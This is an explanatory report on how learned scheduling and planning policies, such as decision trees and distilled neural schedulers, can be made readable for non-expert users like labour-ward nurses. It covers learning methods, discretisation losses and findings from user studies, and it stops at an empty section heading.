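# Interpretability of learned scheduling and planning policies for non-expert users, and what user studies show about it

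## What is a learned decision policy, and who has to understand it?

A decision policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, such as which patient to admit next, which machine to load, or when to change lane. A computer produces a learned policy by fitting it to data or finding it by trial and error. Many learned policies are neural networks, which are long tables of numbers in which a person can't recognise reasons for a decision. Research on interpretability looks for policies, or explanations of policies, that people can follow, and some of it tests the results on human participants. Scheduling is a good test case because schedulers already have policies of their own, and the software's users would be nurses and factory planners, who seldom have any training in machine learning.

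### One choice on a labour ward

*Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues, 2018) describes the work of a "resource nurse", who coordinates everyone else on the labour and delivery floor of a Boston hospital. She assigns nurses to patients and patients to beds, finds technicians for surgery, calls in extra staff, and may delay or cancel a planned caesarean if the floor is too busy. A labour nurse can usually care for two patients, but only one if that patient is pushing or in the operating room, so each assignment affects which ones are possible next.

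Suppose (the case is invented) that one nurse has just come free and three jobs are waiting. A woman has arrived in the waiting room. A caesarean is due to start by ten o'clock. A mother who has recovered from surgery must leave her bed by half past ten, because another patient needs it. A policy for this choice could be a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action:

1. Is the woman in the waiting room in active labour? If yes, admit her. If no, go to question 2.
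2. Is an operating room free? If yes, start the caesarean. If no, move the recovered mother.

The same policy can also be written as a very small neural network. Its inputs are the two answers, written as 1 for yes and 0 for no. For each job, the computer multiplies each answer by its weight below, then adds the results and the constant. The job with the highest total goes next.

| Job | Weight on "active labour" | Weight on "operating room free" | Constant |
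| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admit the new arrival | 3.1 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Start the caesarean | −0.9 | 2.2 | −0.7 |
| Move the recovered mother | −1.6 | −1.3 | 0.8 |

If the woman is not in active labour and an operating room is free, the totals are −1.6, 1.5 and −0.5, so the caesarean comes next, as in the tree. The two forms agree in all four possible situations. But the tree shows directly that the operating room doesn't matter once the woman is in active labour. In the table, the operating-room column holds three weights, and the reader has to work out the totals to learn that these weights never change the decision to admit her. That takes a minute with two inputs, but thirty yes-or-no inputs give over a billion possible situations, and a working network also passes its totals through further layers of weights.

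The list of facts describing the situation (here, the two answers) is the *state*, and the job chosen is the *action*. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) writes a policy π as either π(s) = a, which gives an action for each state, or π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in that state.

A policy can be learned in two main ways. In *learning from demonstration*, the computer receives records of what an expert did in each state and fits a policy that predicts what she would do in a new one. When applied to schedules, this is called apprenticeship scheduling. Gombolay and colleagues had seven resource nurses play a simulation of the ward for two and a half hours, which covered 60 hours of ward time and yielded just over 3,000 decisions. They then fitted a decision tree to those decisions. In *reinforcement learning*, the program has no expert to copy,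 so it tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its policy to raise the total reward over time. It therefore needs somewhere to practise, which in a hospital means a simulator.

### Why schedulers work by rules of thumb

A single worker can do twenty tasks in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders. A computer can instantly sort a list of twenty names, which has just as many possible orders, but scheduling is harder because deadlines, waiting times and shared rooms affect one another. Scheduling with such constraints is *NP-hard*, which roughly means that no known method always finds the best answer without the computing time becoming impractically long as the problem grows. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. For a ward with about ten nurses, twenty rooms, twenty patients and a twelve-hour shift, Gombolay and colleagues put the worst case for an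 exhaustive search at more than 2 to the power of one million.

People cope by using rules that are good enough, such as "earliest deadline first". For an early test of apprenticeship scheduling, Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues, in *Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2016), built an artificial expert that switches between three such rules. When workers travel slowly, it favours tasks that are close by. When many tasks compete for the same equipment, it favours those tasks, with some weight on deadlines. Otherwise it takes the task with the earliest deadline. A real scheduler's rules are harder to identify. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that experts can readily name the facts they consider but have more difficulty describing how they reason about them. This is a large part of the case for learning from their decisions instead of interviewing them.

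The rules also differ from one expert to the next. Paleja, Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling*, point out that factories and hospital wards commonly run quite differently, yet effectively, depending on who is in charge of the shift. A learner that ignores these differences can do worse than any of its teachers. In their example, some drivers pass a slow car on the left and others on the right, and a policy fitted to the average drives into the car. To address this, their personalised neural tree learns a description of each demonstrator along with the policy. The differences also matter to people reading the policy. A nurse may understand it perfectly and still think it wrong because it follows a colleague's way of running the floor rather than her own.

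### Who needs to understand it, and for what

Under the international usability standard ISO 9241-11, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), a system's users include the people who operate it, use its output or maintain it. Patients are stakeholders because the decisions affect them, but they are not necessarily users. For learned policies, it helps to divide users further by what they know and what they would do with an understanding of the policy.

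The resource nurse is an expert in her task, but interpretability researchers would call her a non-expert user because she has no training in machine learning. She needs to predict what the system will recommend in ordinary cases and to override it when it is wrong, often in a hurry. Gombolay and colleagues thought it imprudent to automate her job fully, since practitioners unfamiliar with such automation could make life-threatening mistakes. Their system instead makes recommendations, which she can accept or replace with her own decisions.

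A hospital visitor who shares a corridor with a delivery robot is a layperson in both respects. He mostly needs to predict whether it will stop and which way it will turn. Someone also has to supervise the robot, which takes time from other work. The scheduling model in *Bi-Objective Receding-Horizon Scheduling of Nurses and Hospital Service Robots* (2026) subtracts the hours that nurses spend supervising robots from the hours available for patients. Time spent working out what a policy is doing should presumably be subtracted too.

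The developer needs to correct the policy, so she has to find which input or part of the training led to a bad decision. She may want an explanation of the learning method itself, which Baier, Keane and colleagues associate with more technical users (*Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, 2026). An auditor, such as a hospital safety officer, needs to check that the policy never does certain things. Paleja and colleagues say their trees let a person verify safety constraints and follow a decision step by step. A record of good decisions would not be enough for the auditor, because a branch that no case has reached yet may end in a forbidden action.

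So whether a policy is readable depends on who is reading it. Some researchers write policies as short computer programs, which suits developers, but *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that such programs are typically of little use to laypeople. An explanation for ordinary users has to use high-level terms, according to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). On the ward, that would mean saying "she is in active labour" instead of listing the measurements that show it.

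### Four properties that are easy to confuse

*Interpretability* has no agreed definition. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers claimed interpretability without defining it, and asked that every such claim specify a meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes the concept as ill-defined. In this report, interpretability means how well a given person can understand why a policy makes the choices it does.

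*Simulatability* is narrower and easier to test. A person can simulate a policy if she can work out the action herself from the state and a description of the policy in a reasonable time. Lipton observes that for a tree this may mean either following one path or understanding the whole tree, which can grow much faster than the path. A full tree with ten yes-or-no questions on every path has 1,024 endings, so a person can easily trace one decision through it but can't keep the whole tree in mind. He concludes that no type of model is inherently readable, and that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

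A policy can be simulatable, in the sense that a person can follow its steps to the correct output, without showing that person why the output is right. For example, if a decision tree first tests whether "feature 7" is above 0.31, anyone on the ward could follow it, but nobody would learn the reason for its decision. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) uses a stricter definition of "simulatable" that also requires a person to be able to understand every input and part of the model, which would exclude this tree. The looser sense is the relevant one for experiments that ask participants to compute a policy's output, since a correct answer shows that they followed the steps and may show nothing more.

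*Usability* has the firmest definition of the four. ISO defines it as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users achieve their goals. Efficiency relates the results to the time, effort and money used, and satisfaction is the extent to which users' responses to the system meet their needs and expectations. The standard, which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2023, adds that usability is "not an attribute of a product". The claim that decision trees are usable is therefore incomplete until we say who uses them, for what and where. A tree that a student traces without error at a desk could be useless to a nurse who has ten seconds. A system can also be usable without being interpretable, as with satellite navigation, which gets most drivers to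 their destination without their knowing how it picks the route.

*Trustworthiness* concerns whether a policy deserves reliance, not whether people feel at ease with it. Lipton argues that it matters both how often a model is right and in which cases. If it errs only where people would err too, handing over control does no harm on average. If it errs on cases that people find easy, there may always be an advantage in keeping a person in charge. He also retells the case of a pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. This was true in the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. Anyone could read the rule "asthma, so lower priority" in a decision tree, but following it would be dangerous. A doctor would probably object to the rule, but a layperson might find it clear and not question it.

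Gombolay and colleagues invited 15 labour nurses in Boston, none of whom had supplied training data, to play the simulation with advice from the learned tree. In one trial the advice was the policy's top choice, and in the other the researchers inverted the policy's ranking to produce bad advice. The nurses accepted 114 of 129 good recommendations and rejected 112 of 127 bad ones. Some of the bad advice was infeasible as well as unwise, which makes the rejections less impressive, but the results are still decent evidence that the tree had captured sensible practice. They are not evidence that the tree was interpretable, because the nurses judged recommendations one at a time and did not need to read the policy behind them.

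### Readable models and added explanations

Researchers can make a policy understandable in two ways. One is to give the policy itself a readable form, such as a small tree or a short list of rules. The other is to keep an opaque policy and add an explanation afterwards, which researchers call *post-hoc*. The distinction is old and still standard, and *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining reinforcement learning, opens its review of the field with it. Saulières's survey of more than 250 papers published up to 2024 lists 54 works that build a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable stand-in to an opaque one. For decision trees, stand-ins are more common, with 17 works compared with 10 that build the tree directly.

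The difference matters most to someone who relies on the explanation to check the policy. A tree that is itself the policy shows which action will be taken, but a tree that stands in for a network is only as reliable as its fidelity, meaning how often it gives the same action as the network. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) notes that designers keep stand-ins simple so that people can understand them, and that a simple model usually cannot account for every decision of a complex one. An auditor who approves the stand-in has therefore approved a different model from the one that will run. Explanations in words can be even less faithful. Lipton describes a game-playing program with a second model that puts its strategy into sentences. Because the second model was trained to reproduce explanations from human players, its sentences can be plausible without being true of the program.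 Lipton grants that adding an explanation to an opaque policy has one clear advantage, which is that the policy keeps whatever performance it had.

Explanations also differ in scope. A whole-policy explanation covers what the system would do in any state, as the two-question tree does. A single-decision explanation covers one action in one state. A common example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of the input that most influenced a choice. Each map holds only for its own input, and Lipton warns that changing a single pixel can produce a very different map. A readable policy such as the tree provides both kinds of explanation, because the path through the tree explains the decision at its end. The nurse looking at a recommendation may want only that path, while the auditor needs the whole tree.

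A correct explanation of one decision can leave out what a scheduler most wants to know. Baier and colleagues argue that methods built for one-off predictions fall short when decisions form a series. These methods can show which features led to an action, but not how the action serves the longer-term goal or how the system expects to deal with the consequences. Suppose a policy delays a caesarean although an operating room is free. An explanation that highlights "operating room free" will puzzle the nurse, who needs to know that an emergency is likely within the hour and the room should stay empty for it. A decision tree does not automatically provide this reason either. Its path lists the tests that the current state passed, so the reason appears only if someone included the likelihood of an emergency among those tests.

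## How can a scheduling policy be learned in a form people can read?

Decision trees are easy to read but awkward to train. Most current learning methods rely on gradient descent, which measures the error in the model's output and shifts every number in the model slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This only works if a slight shift has a slight effect. A tree might contain the test "is the deadline less than 40 minutes away?". Changing 40 to 41 usually alters no decision and occasionally reverses one, so the error doesn't show which way to adjust the number.

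Older methods build the tree without gradients. They work from a fixed set of records and add one question at a time, each time picking the one that best separates the recorded actions. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, points out that these choices are only locally best, so the finished tree is often worse than it could be. Reinforcement learning adds another problem, because the records change whenever the policy does. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, describe earlier attempts to keep up by relearning the tree from scratch, which was inefficient and might never settle on a policy. *SPOT* (2025), a more recent paper on optimising tree policies, still calls the task "notoriously difficult".

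One common workaround is to train a softened tree and harden it afterwards, which is called discretisation. The other is to train a neural network and then fit an ordinary tree to its decisions, which is called distillation.

### A tree with graded tests

A differentiable decision tree has the same layout as an ordinary one, but each test returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. In the version that Paleja and colleagues use for scheduling, the number at each node is

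y = σ[α ψ·(β∘x − φ)]

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the list of facts describing the situation, with a few extra numbers for the style of the person being imitated.
- β holds a weight for each fact, and ∘ means multiplying the two lists item by item.
- φ holds a threshold for each fact, so β∘x − φ is a list of margins that show how far each weighted fact lies above or below its threshold.
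- ψ holds an importance between 0 and 1 for each fact. The dot means multiplying each margin by its importance and adding up the results.
- α sets how steeply the answer changes around the threshold.
- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Zero becomes 0.5, large positive numbers come close to 1 and large negative ones come close to 0.

The result, y, is the probability that the answer at the node is yes. A situation therefore follows every path through the tree at once, and each path's weight is the product of the probabilities along it. The leaf at the end of a path holds a probability for each action, and the policy's output is the weighted average of all the leaves. Every step is smooth, so gradient descent can adjust the nodes' thresholds and weights together with the leaves.

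How well this works depends on the learning method. Silva and colleagues studied a toy problem with four states and a correct threshold of 2.5, and calculated the thresholds at which training would stop if the tree started with good leaves. With Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action, training could stop at five different thresholds, only one of which was correct. With policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of the actions directly, it could stop only at about 2.465. Although the problem is very small, this result is why the team trained its trees with policy gradients, and most later work has done the same.

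### One tree for several schedulers

Schedulers differ in style, so Paleja and colleagues give each demonstrator a personal embedding, ω, a list of two or three numbers that the computer learns along with the tree. These are the extra numbers in x, so any node can use them in its test.

The simplest of their three test tasks shows why this helps. An artificial expert sees two values, x and z, and answers 1 or 0. When x is 1, one type of expert answers 1 if z is positive, and the other type answers 1 if z is negative. A tree that sees only x and z can't predict both types correctly. A differentiable tree predicted 55.28% of the experts' answers without ω and 97.30% with it.

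Training could produce a tree that does not use ω and only imitates the average expert. To discourage this, a second tree-shaped network estimates ω from what a person did in each situation, and the training objective favours parameters that make this estimate accurate. For a new person, the system starts from the average style and updates ω after each decision they make, while the rest of the tree stays fixed.

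The tree also learns from comparisons between tasks. Suppose a nurse can admit a patient, start a caesarean or move a recovered mother, and she starts the caesarean. The computer subtracts the facts about admitting from the facts about the caesarean and labels the result 1 ("preferred"). It does the same for moving the mother, then reverses both subtractions and labels those results 0. This one decision yields four training examples, and a choice among 20 tasks yields 38. The earlier apprenticeship-scheduling work used such comparisons, and Paleja and colleagues added ω to them.

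This helps the tree learn general preferences such as "take the closer task" instead of "take task 7". But the tree only compares two tasks at a time, so to find the next task, a person must compare every task with every other and see which comes out ahead most often. Any one comparison is easy to follow, but the whole choice is not, because following the formula literally for 20 tasks means going through the tree 380 times.

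### From graded tests to yes-or-no questions

After training, Paleja and colleagues convert the model into an ordinary tree with one yes-or-no question per node. At each node, they set the largest importance in ψ to 1 and the rest to 0, so that only one fact counts. They raise α to infinity, which turns the gradual slope into a sharp step. At each leaf, they keep only the most probable action.

Discretising a node can change its decision, although it does not in this invented example. The node uses two facts, a task's urgency and its closeness to the nurse, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Let α = 5, β = (1, 1), φ = (0.5, 0.6) and ψ = (0.9, 0.1). For a task with urgency 0.8 and closeness 0.3, the margins are 0.3 and −0.3. Weighted by importance, they add up to 0.27 − 0.03 = 0.24. Multiplying by 5 gives 1.2, and the sigmoid of 1.2 is 0.77, which favours yes. The discretised node tests only whether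 urgency is above 0.5, so its result is also yes.

A task with urgency 0.48 and closeness 0.9 has margins of −0.02 and 0.3, and the weighted sum is −0.018 + 0.03 = 0.012. Multiplying by 5 gives 0.06, and the graded node returns 0.515, a slight yes. The discretised node returns no, because 0.48 is below 0.5. If the "yes" leaf gives "do it now" a probability of 0.9 and the "no" leaf gives it 0.2, the graded tree gives "do it now" a probability of 0.56. The discretised tree gives it 0.2, so the task is put off.

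The decision reversed because closeness was dropped, not because the slope became steeper. If α had gone to infinity and ψ had stayed the same, 0.515 would have become a firm yes. The damage therefore depends on how much the dropped facts mattered. If urgency and closeness are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this node and its discretised version lean opposite ways in about 3% of cases. With importances of 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, that would rise to about 21%.

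Steepening by itself can change which action a tree with several nodes chooses, because the tree stops averaging over its branches. Suppose the top node gives "no" a probability of 0.55, and the second node on that branch gives "yes" a probability of 0.55. That path leads to action B, and every other path leads to action A. The graded tree gives B a probability of 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30 and A about 0.70, so it favours A. The discretised tree follows the likelier branch at each node and chooses B.

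A discretised personalised tree can't work out a new person's ω, so Paleja and colleagues run the graded version beforehand or alongside it to supply the numbers. Some of the tree's questions may also be about ω itself. A question like "Is the second style number above 0.4?" has a clear yes-or-no answer but would mean nothing to a nurse.

### What discretisation costs

Paleja and colleagues measured how often each model predicted the demonstrator's actual choice in cases it had not seen.

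| Model | Two-type task | Synthetic scheduling | Taxi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graded tree with ω | 97.30% | 96.13% | 88.22% |
| The same tree, discretised | 96.13% | 99.66% | 77.73% |
| Ordinary tree fitted with the learned ω | 53.66% | 32.85% | 87.85% |
| Graded tree without ω | 55.28% | 52.35% | 76.70% |
| Ordinary tree without ω | 55.76% | 32.40% | 74.90% |

In the scheduling task, two workers share 20 tasks with deadlines, waiting times and travel, and artificial schedulers choose the order by weighing deadline, distance and task number. Discretisation improved accuracy on this task by about three and a half points. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Paleja and colleagues suggested that the simpler tree may have been less prone to overfitting, or learning accidents of the training data. This explanation is plausible but untested.

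The taxi task had the opposite result, a loss of more than ten points. The driver has to fetch a passenger either from the city, where one is always waiting but traffic can take an hour, or from a village, where there is no traffic but the wait for a passenger may be just as long. Paleja and colleagues call this "real-world data", and another reviewer objected to that label because the task is a toy grid world. People supplied the data by writing decision trees for the imaginary driver. The researchers collected 98 trees, discarded 28 that never completed the task, and used the other 70 to generate the decisions.

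This makes the loss more surprising, since every demonstrator's policy was a readable tree to begin with. An ordinary tree that the researchers fitted from scratch, with the learned ω among its inputs, reached 87.85%, almost as much as the graded model (third row of the table). This suggests that the discretisation step failed to find a tree of yes-or-no questions that could do the task well. But refitting did very badly on the other two tasks, so someone who needs a readable tree would have to try both methods and compare the results.

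These figures also weight all mistakes equally. Putting a caesarean second when the nurse put it first counts the same whether it causes a minute's delay or an emergency. In reinforcement learning, the reward measures the consequences more directly, and Silva and colleagues report it for four simulated tasks. In the table, a rule list is a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action.

| Policy | Cart pole | Lunar lander | Wildfire tracking | StarCraft II mini-game |
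| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |
| Graded tree | 500 | 97.9 | −32.0 | 6.6 |
| Graded tree, discretised | 499.5 | −88.0 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
| Graded rule list | 500 | 84.5 | −32.3 | 11.3 |
| Graded rule list, discretised | 414.4 | −78.4 | −39.8 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary tree fitted to the best model's decisions | 66.3 | −280.9 | −67.9 | −3.0 |

In cart pole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, the discretised tree lost almost no reward. In wildfire tracking, where two drones follow two fires, it lost a little and still did much better than the neural network. But in lunar lander, the graded tree had the highest reward, 97.9, and discretisation cut it to −88. Silva and colleagues later gave participants the cart-pole policies, so their user study did not test readers on a tree that discretisation had made much worse.

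The paper doesn't explain why performance fell in lunar lander, but its method of discretisation is cruder than the later one. Each node has a single threshold for the weighted sum of all the facts. When the researchers discretise a node, they keep only the fact with the largest weight and divide the threshold by that weight. For example, if the weights are 0.6 and 0.5, the threshold is 0.55 and both facts are 0.8, the weighted sum is 0.88. With α = 5, the node outputs yes with probability 0.84. After discretisation, the node tests only whether the first fact exceeds 0.55/0.6, or about 0.92, so it outputs no. The threshold was suited to the sum of both facts, so it is too high for one alone. This is presumably why Paleja and colleagues gave every fact its own threshold and a separate importance.

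Errors can also build up over time, which the accuracy figures don't capture. A wrong action changes the next situation, which may be one that was rare in training. A scheduler that reproduces 96% of recorded decisions could still produce a poor schedule if the other 4% come early in the shift.

### Copying a neural scheduler into a tree

Distillation starts from a neural network that already works. *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Decima, a 2019 scheduler that uses reinforcement learning to assign computing jobs to machines. Each job consists of stages, and some stages can't begin until others have finished. Decima repeatedly chooses which stage to run next and how many processors, called executors, that stage may use.

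The researchers ran Decima on 500 jobs built from TPC-H, a standard set of database queries, and recorded its choices. They described every waiting stage by ten facts that schedulers already use in hand-written rules, such as the work left in the stage, the work left on the longest chain of stages that depend on it, and whether its job was the last one served. They then paired each stage that Decima favoured with one that it passed over, which gave 252,472 pairs, and fitted an ordinary decision tree to predict which of the two Decima favoured. The tree is the part people can read, and like the personalised trees, it compares two candidates. The finished scheduler uses it to compare the waiting stages in pairs and runs the stage with the most wins.

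On 500 other jobs, the tree picked Decima's choice in 94.3% of pairs and 91.8% of full scheduling decisions. A version that compared three stages at a time scored 90.3% and 89.9%. Hu and colleagues then measured how long 20 jobs took on average to finish on 20 executors:

| Scheduler | Average completion time |
| --- | --- |
| First come, first served | 363.1 s |
| Equal shares for all jobs | 263.7 s |
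| Decima | 198.9 s |
| Tree, comparing pairs | 191.9 s |
| Tree, comparing threes | 191.5 s |

The tree does better than Decima because it copies only Decima's choice of the next stage and leaves the number of executors to a simple rule that gives every job an equal share. With Decima's own allocation restored, completion times rose, and in a test with 5,000 jobs arriving over time they returned to roughly Decima's level. The gain is also small, at about 4%, and average times vary by some 45 seconds from run to run. So the result doesn't show that a readable policy schedules better than a neural one. The tree can still differ from Decima in about one in twelve decisions with little or no increase in completion times, probably because many of those choices hardly matter.

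The tree was also easier to repair than Decima. Hu and colleagues picked ten cases that Decima handled badly, and training it further on them barely helped. In the first case, the average completion time went from 21.58 to 21.62 seconds. They then refitted the tree to the equal-shares scheduler's decisions on the same cases, and its time fell from 18.03 to about 16.6 seconds, while its overall performance worsened by only about 1%. The equal-shares scheduler itself took 16.58 seconds, so the tree had learned an existing rule for these cases rather than a better one. The researchers did not ask any cluster administrators to read the trees, some of which could have up to 1,000 leaves.

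The records cover only situations the network reached, so a mistake may take the tree into a situation that no record covers. This probably explains some of the poor results in the last row of Silva and colleagues' table, since they fitted that tree once to a batch of recorded decisions. The usual remedy, called DAgger, is to let the tree act, record what the network would have done in the situations that come up, add these decisions to the earlier records and fit the tree again. VIPER, a 2018 method, also gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would greatly worsen the outcome.

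Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, used this kind of loop to turn neural policies into trees and then into short Python programs. Each test in a tree could use the difference between two facts, such as how far the ball is from the player. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games and came close on the other two. Trees that tested one fact at a time scored well below the networks, however many nodes they had, so some of what discretisation loses may come from allowing only one fact per test. The method still failed at some harder control tasks, including two with walking and hopping robots.

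More recent work tries to lose less performance when copying a policy into a tree. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) combines the two approaches by distilling a neural controller into a differentiable tree. It adds questions only where they are needed instead of filling every level, because changing a question near the top of a full tree can disrupt everything below it. With enough questions, these lopsided trees came closer to the neural controller's reward than full trees with the same number of questions. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) instead prunes a distilled tree step by step and records the reward after each cut.

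### Training the readable policy directly

The most direct way to avoid a loss in conversion is to train the readable tree itself. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduced SYMPOL, which does this with an ordinary tree whose questions each test one fact. Marton's thesis develops the same method and explains the straight-through operator that makes it possible. The tree answers every question with a firm yes or no when it makes a decision, but the computer treats those answers as matters of degree when it works out how to adjust the tree. This gives only an approximate direction for the adjustment, but the reward during training is always the reward earned by the tree that people will read.

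Marton describes this as reinforcement learning "without information loss", which is accurate in the sense that there is no longer a conversion step that could lose information. The tree may still do worse than a neural network, since a small tree whose questions each test one fact may be unable to express the best policy.

Other methods keep the graded tree and try to bring it closer to its readable version. Paleja and colleagues' later system, ICCT (2022), builds the sharpening into training. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) adds a penalty that pushes each node to rely on a few facts. In the invented node above, the penalty would push the importances from 0.55 and 0.45 towards 0.9 and 0.1. With this penalty, the graded tree is also the policy in use, so reading each node by its main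 fact gives a good approximation of the policy but misses the smaller weights.

Some recent scheduling work builds on rules that factories already use instead of learning trees of raw facts. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) presents ProRL, which writes a short program for choosing among five standard rules, such as "shortest processing time first". ProRL randomly changes the program's structure, tunes the numbers in each version through trial runs, and keeps the best version. It doesn't need gradients or a neural network to copy. The researchers report that ProRL produced better schedules than the standard rules and the neural schedulers they compared it with, even when training was limited to 100 practice runs.

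One of its programs fits in five lines. It describes the shop floor with five numbers: machine load balance (LD), the share of machines available (AM), the share of operations available (AO), and two measures of how evenly the remaining work is spread (JD and ST). If 1.00 + 0.79 LD − 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO − 0.84 JD − 1.84 ST is above zero, the program picks the job with the most work remaining. Otherwise, it computes a second sum of the same kind and uses it to choose between the job with the fewest operations left and the one with the shortest processing time. If all five numbers are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235, so the job with the most work remaining goes next. If ST then rises to 0.8, the first sum is −0.317 and the second is 0.453, so the job with the fewest operations left goes next.

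A factory planner would recognise the three rules at once and could edit the program without retraining anything. She would find it much harder to say why the program switches between them, because each condition is a weighted sum, like the rows of the small neural network in the labour-ward example. *Factorized Scheduling Principle* (2026) takes a related approach, learning a formula that gives each job a priority. Its rules carried over to systems of other sizes, though the method doesn't guarantee that an exact rule exists for every size.

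### Which policy is the reader looking at?

A hospital could let a discretised or distilled tree make the decisions, or use it only to explain the model it came from. If the tree makes the decisions, the remaining question is whether it performs well enough, and that has to be tested on the tree itself. In lunar lander, for example, Silva and colleagues' graded tree scored 97.9, but the discretised version scored −88.

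If the readable tree is used only to explain the graded tree or the neural network, its explanations can be wrong, because neither discretisation nor distillation guarantees that it makes the same decisions. For Decima, the tree matched 91.8% of decisions, so about one time in twelve it would explain a choice that Decima didn't make. This was measured on jobs much like the training jobs, and the match could be lower for unusual jobs, where an administrator is most likely to want an explanation.

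Paleja and colleagues compared each version of their tree with the demonstrators but did not compare the two versions with each other. If both versions were tested on the same decisions, their accuracies still limit how often they can agree. In the taxi task, the versions were 88.22% and 77.73% accurate, so they must agree on between 66% and 90% of decisions. In synthetic scheduling, they must agree on about 96%. The same procedure therefore produced a close copy in synthetic scheduling but may not have in the taxi task, so each new tree needs its own check.

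Directly training the readable policy removes this problem, because there is no second model whose decisions could differ. The personalised trees only partly remove it. Even when the discretised tree makes every decision, the graded model running beside it supplies the numbers in ω. An auditor can read all the branches, including those that depend on ω, but she can't work out from the tree alone which of them will apply to a new nurse.

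## What makes one readable policy easier to follow than another?

The tree that Hu and colleagues distilled from Decima could have up to 1,000 leaves, while one of the ProRL programs fits in five lines. People can inspect every step of both, but the short program is easier to follow. Lipton argues that no type of model is inherently readable, because people have limited time and can hold only a few things in mind. This applies to weighted sums as well as trees. A weighted sum of three facts takes three multiplications and two additions, but nobody on a busy ward is going to work out one with 300 facts. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) applies the argument to sets of rules, since 5,000 rules are much harder to work through than five.

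### Long paths and large trees

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues tested how the shape of a tree affects its readers. Their trees were small, with 3 to 11 leaves, and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles using familiar features, such as whether the animal gives milk. Sixty-nine people sorted animals by hand, and 52 of them went on to harder tasks, such as working out which features would have to change to put an animal in a different class.

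The depth of the leaf that held the answer mattered most. When the researchers moved the answer further down but kept the number of leaves and branches per question the same, sorting took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and people rated the question harder in 16. Extra leaves also slowed people down, but less, and hardly at all if the answer was near the top. This makes sense because someone tracing a single case can ignore the other branches.

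The participants also rated whole trees. Across 11 trees, the average rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, but only 0.57 with the depth of the tree. Path length should therefore matter most to a nurse who checks one recommendation, and the number of leaves to an auditor who reviews the whole tree. Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the questions that settle the most common or important cases near the top, which would help the nurse even if the tree stayed the same size.

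Wording also mattered. People had more trouble checking negated statements than they had with answers deeper in the tree or with extra leaves, so "Is an operating room free?" is probably a better question than "Is no operating room free?".

All the participants worked or studied in computing, but experience still made a difference. When classifying animals, data-mining experts were right 99% of the time and students only slightly less often. When asked what would change an animal's class, the experts scored 96% and the students 83%. The hardest task was to find an unusual property, such as a bird being unable to fly, by comparing branches. The experts scored 89% on it and the students 64%. Nurses with no training in reading decision trees might do even worse on questions that involve more than one path.

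### A short tree can require a long calculation

The scheduling trees of Paleja and colleagues compare two tasks at a time, so the size of a tree is a poor measure of the work needed for a whole decision. With three tasks, A, B and C, a person has to go through the tree six times, comparing A with B, A with C, B with A, B with C, C with A and C with B. With n tasks, it takes n(n − 1) passes, or 380 for 20 tasks. If swapping two tasks always reverses the answer, half of the passes are redundant, so three tasks need only three passes and 20 tasks need 190.

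The experts in the animal study took a median of about 13 seconds to sort one animal. At that speed, 190 passes take 41 minutes and 380 take 82 minutes. If each pass has an independent 1% chance of error, a person has only about a 15% chance of completing 190 passes without a mistake. One mistake may not change which task is selected, but the person can't easily tell whether it did.

One shortcut is to keep the winner of each comparison and compare it with the next task. This takes only 19 passes for 20 tasks, but it is reliable only if the tree ranks tasks consistently, which even a tiny tree may not do. For example, under a hypothetical policy, the nurse takes the closer task if it is more than ten minutes closer than the other, and otherwise takes the one with the earlier deadline.

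| Task | Walking time | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 minutes | 12:00 |
| B | 8 minutes | 11:00 |
| C | 16 minutes | 10:00 |

B beats A because the distances are similar and B's deadline is earlier. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because A is 16 minutes closer. The nurse could check each comparison in seconds and still not know which task to do next, because each task wins once. Counting wins produces a tie, and the shortcut can select any of the three depending on which pair she compares first.

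A policy that gives each task its own score avoids this problem. It needs 20 calculations for 20 tasks, and the scores can't rank task A above B, B above C, and C above A. Each calculation may be harder than a pass through the tree, but the person does far fewer of them.

### Unfamiliar concepts cost more than extra rules

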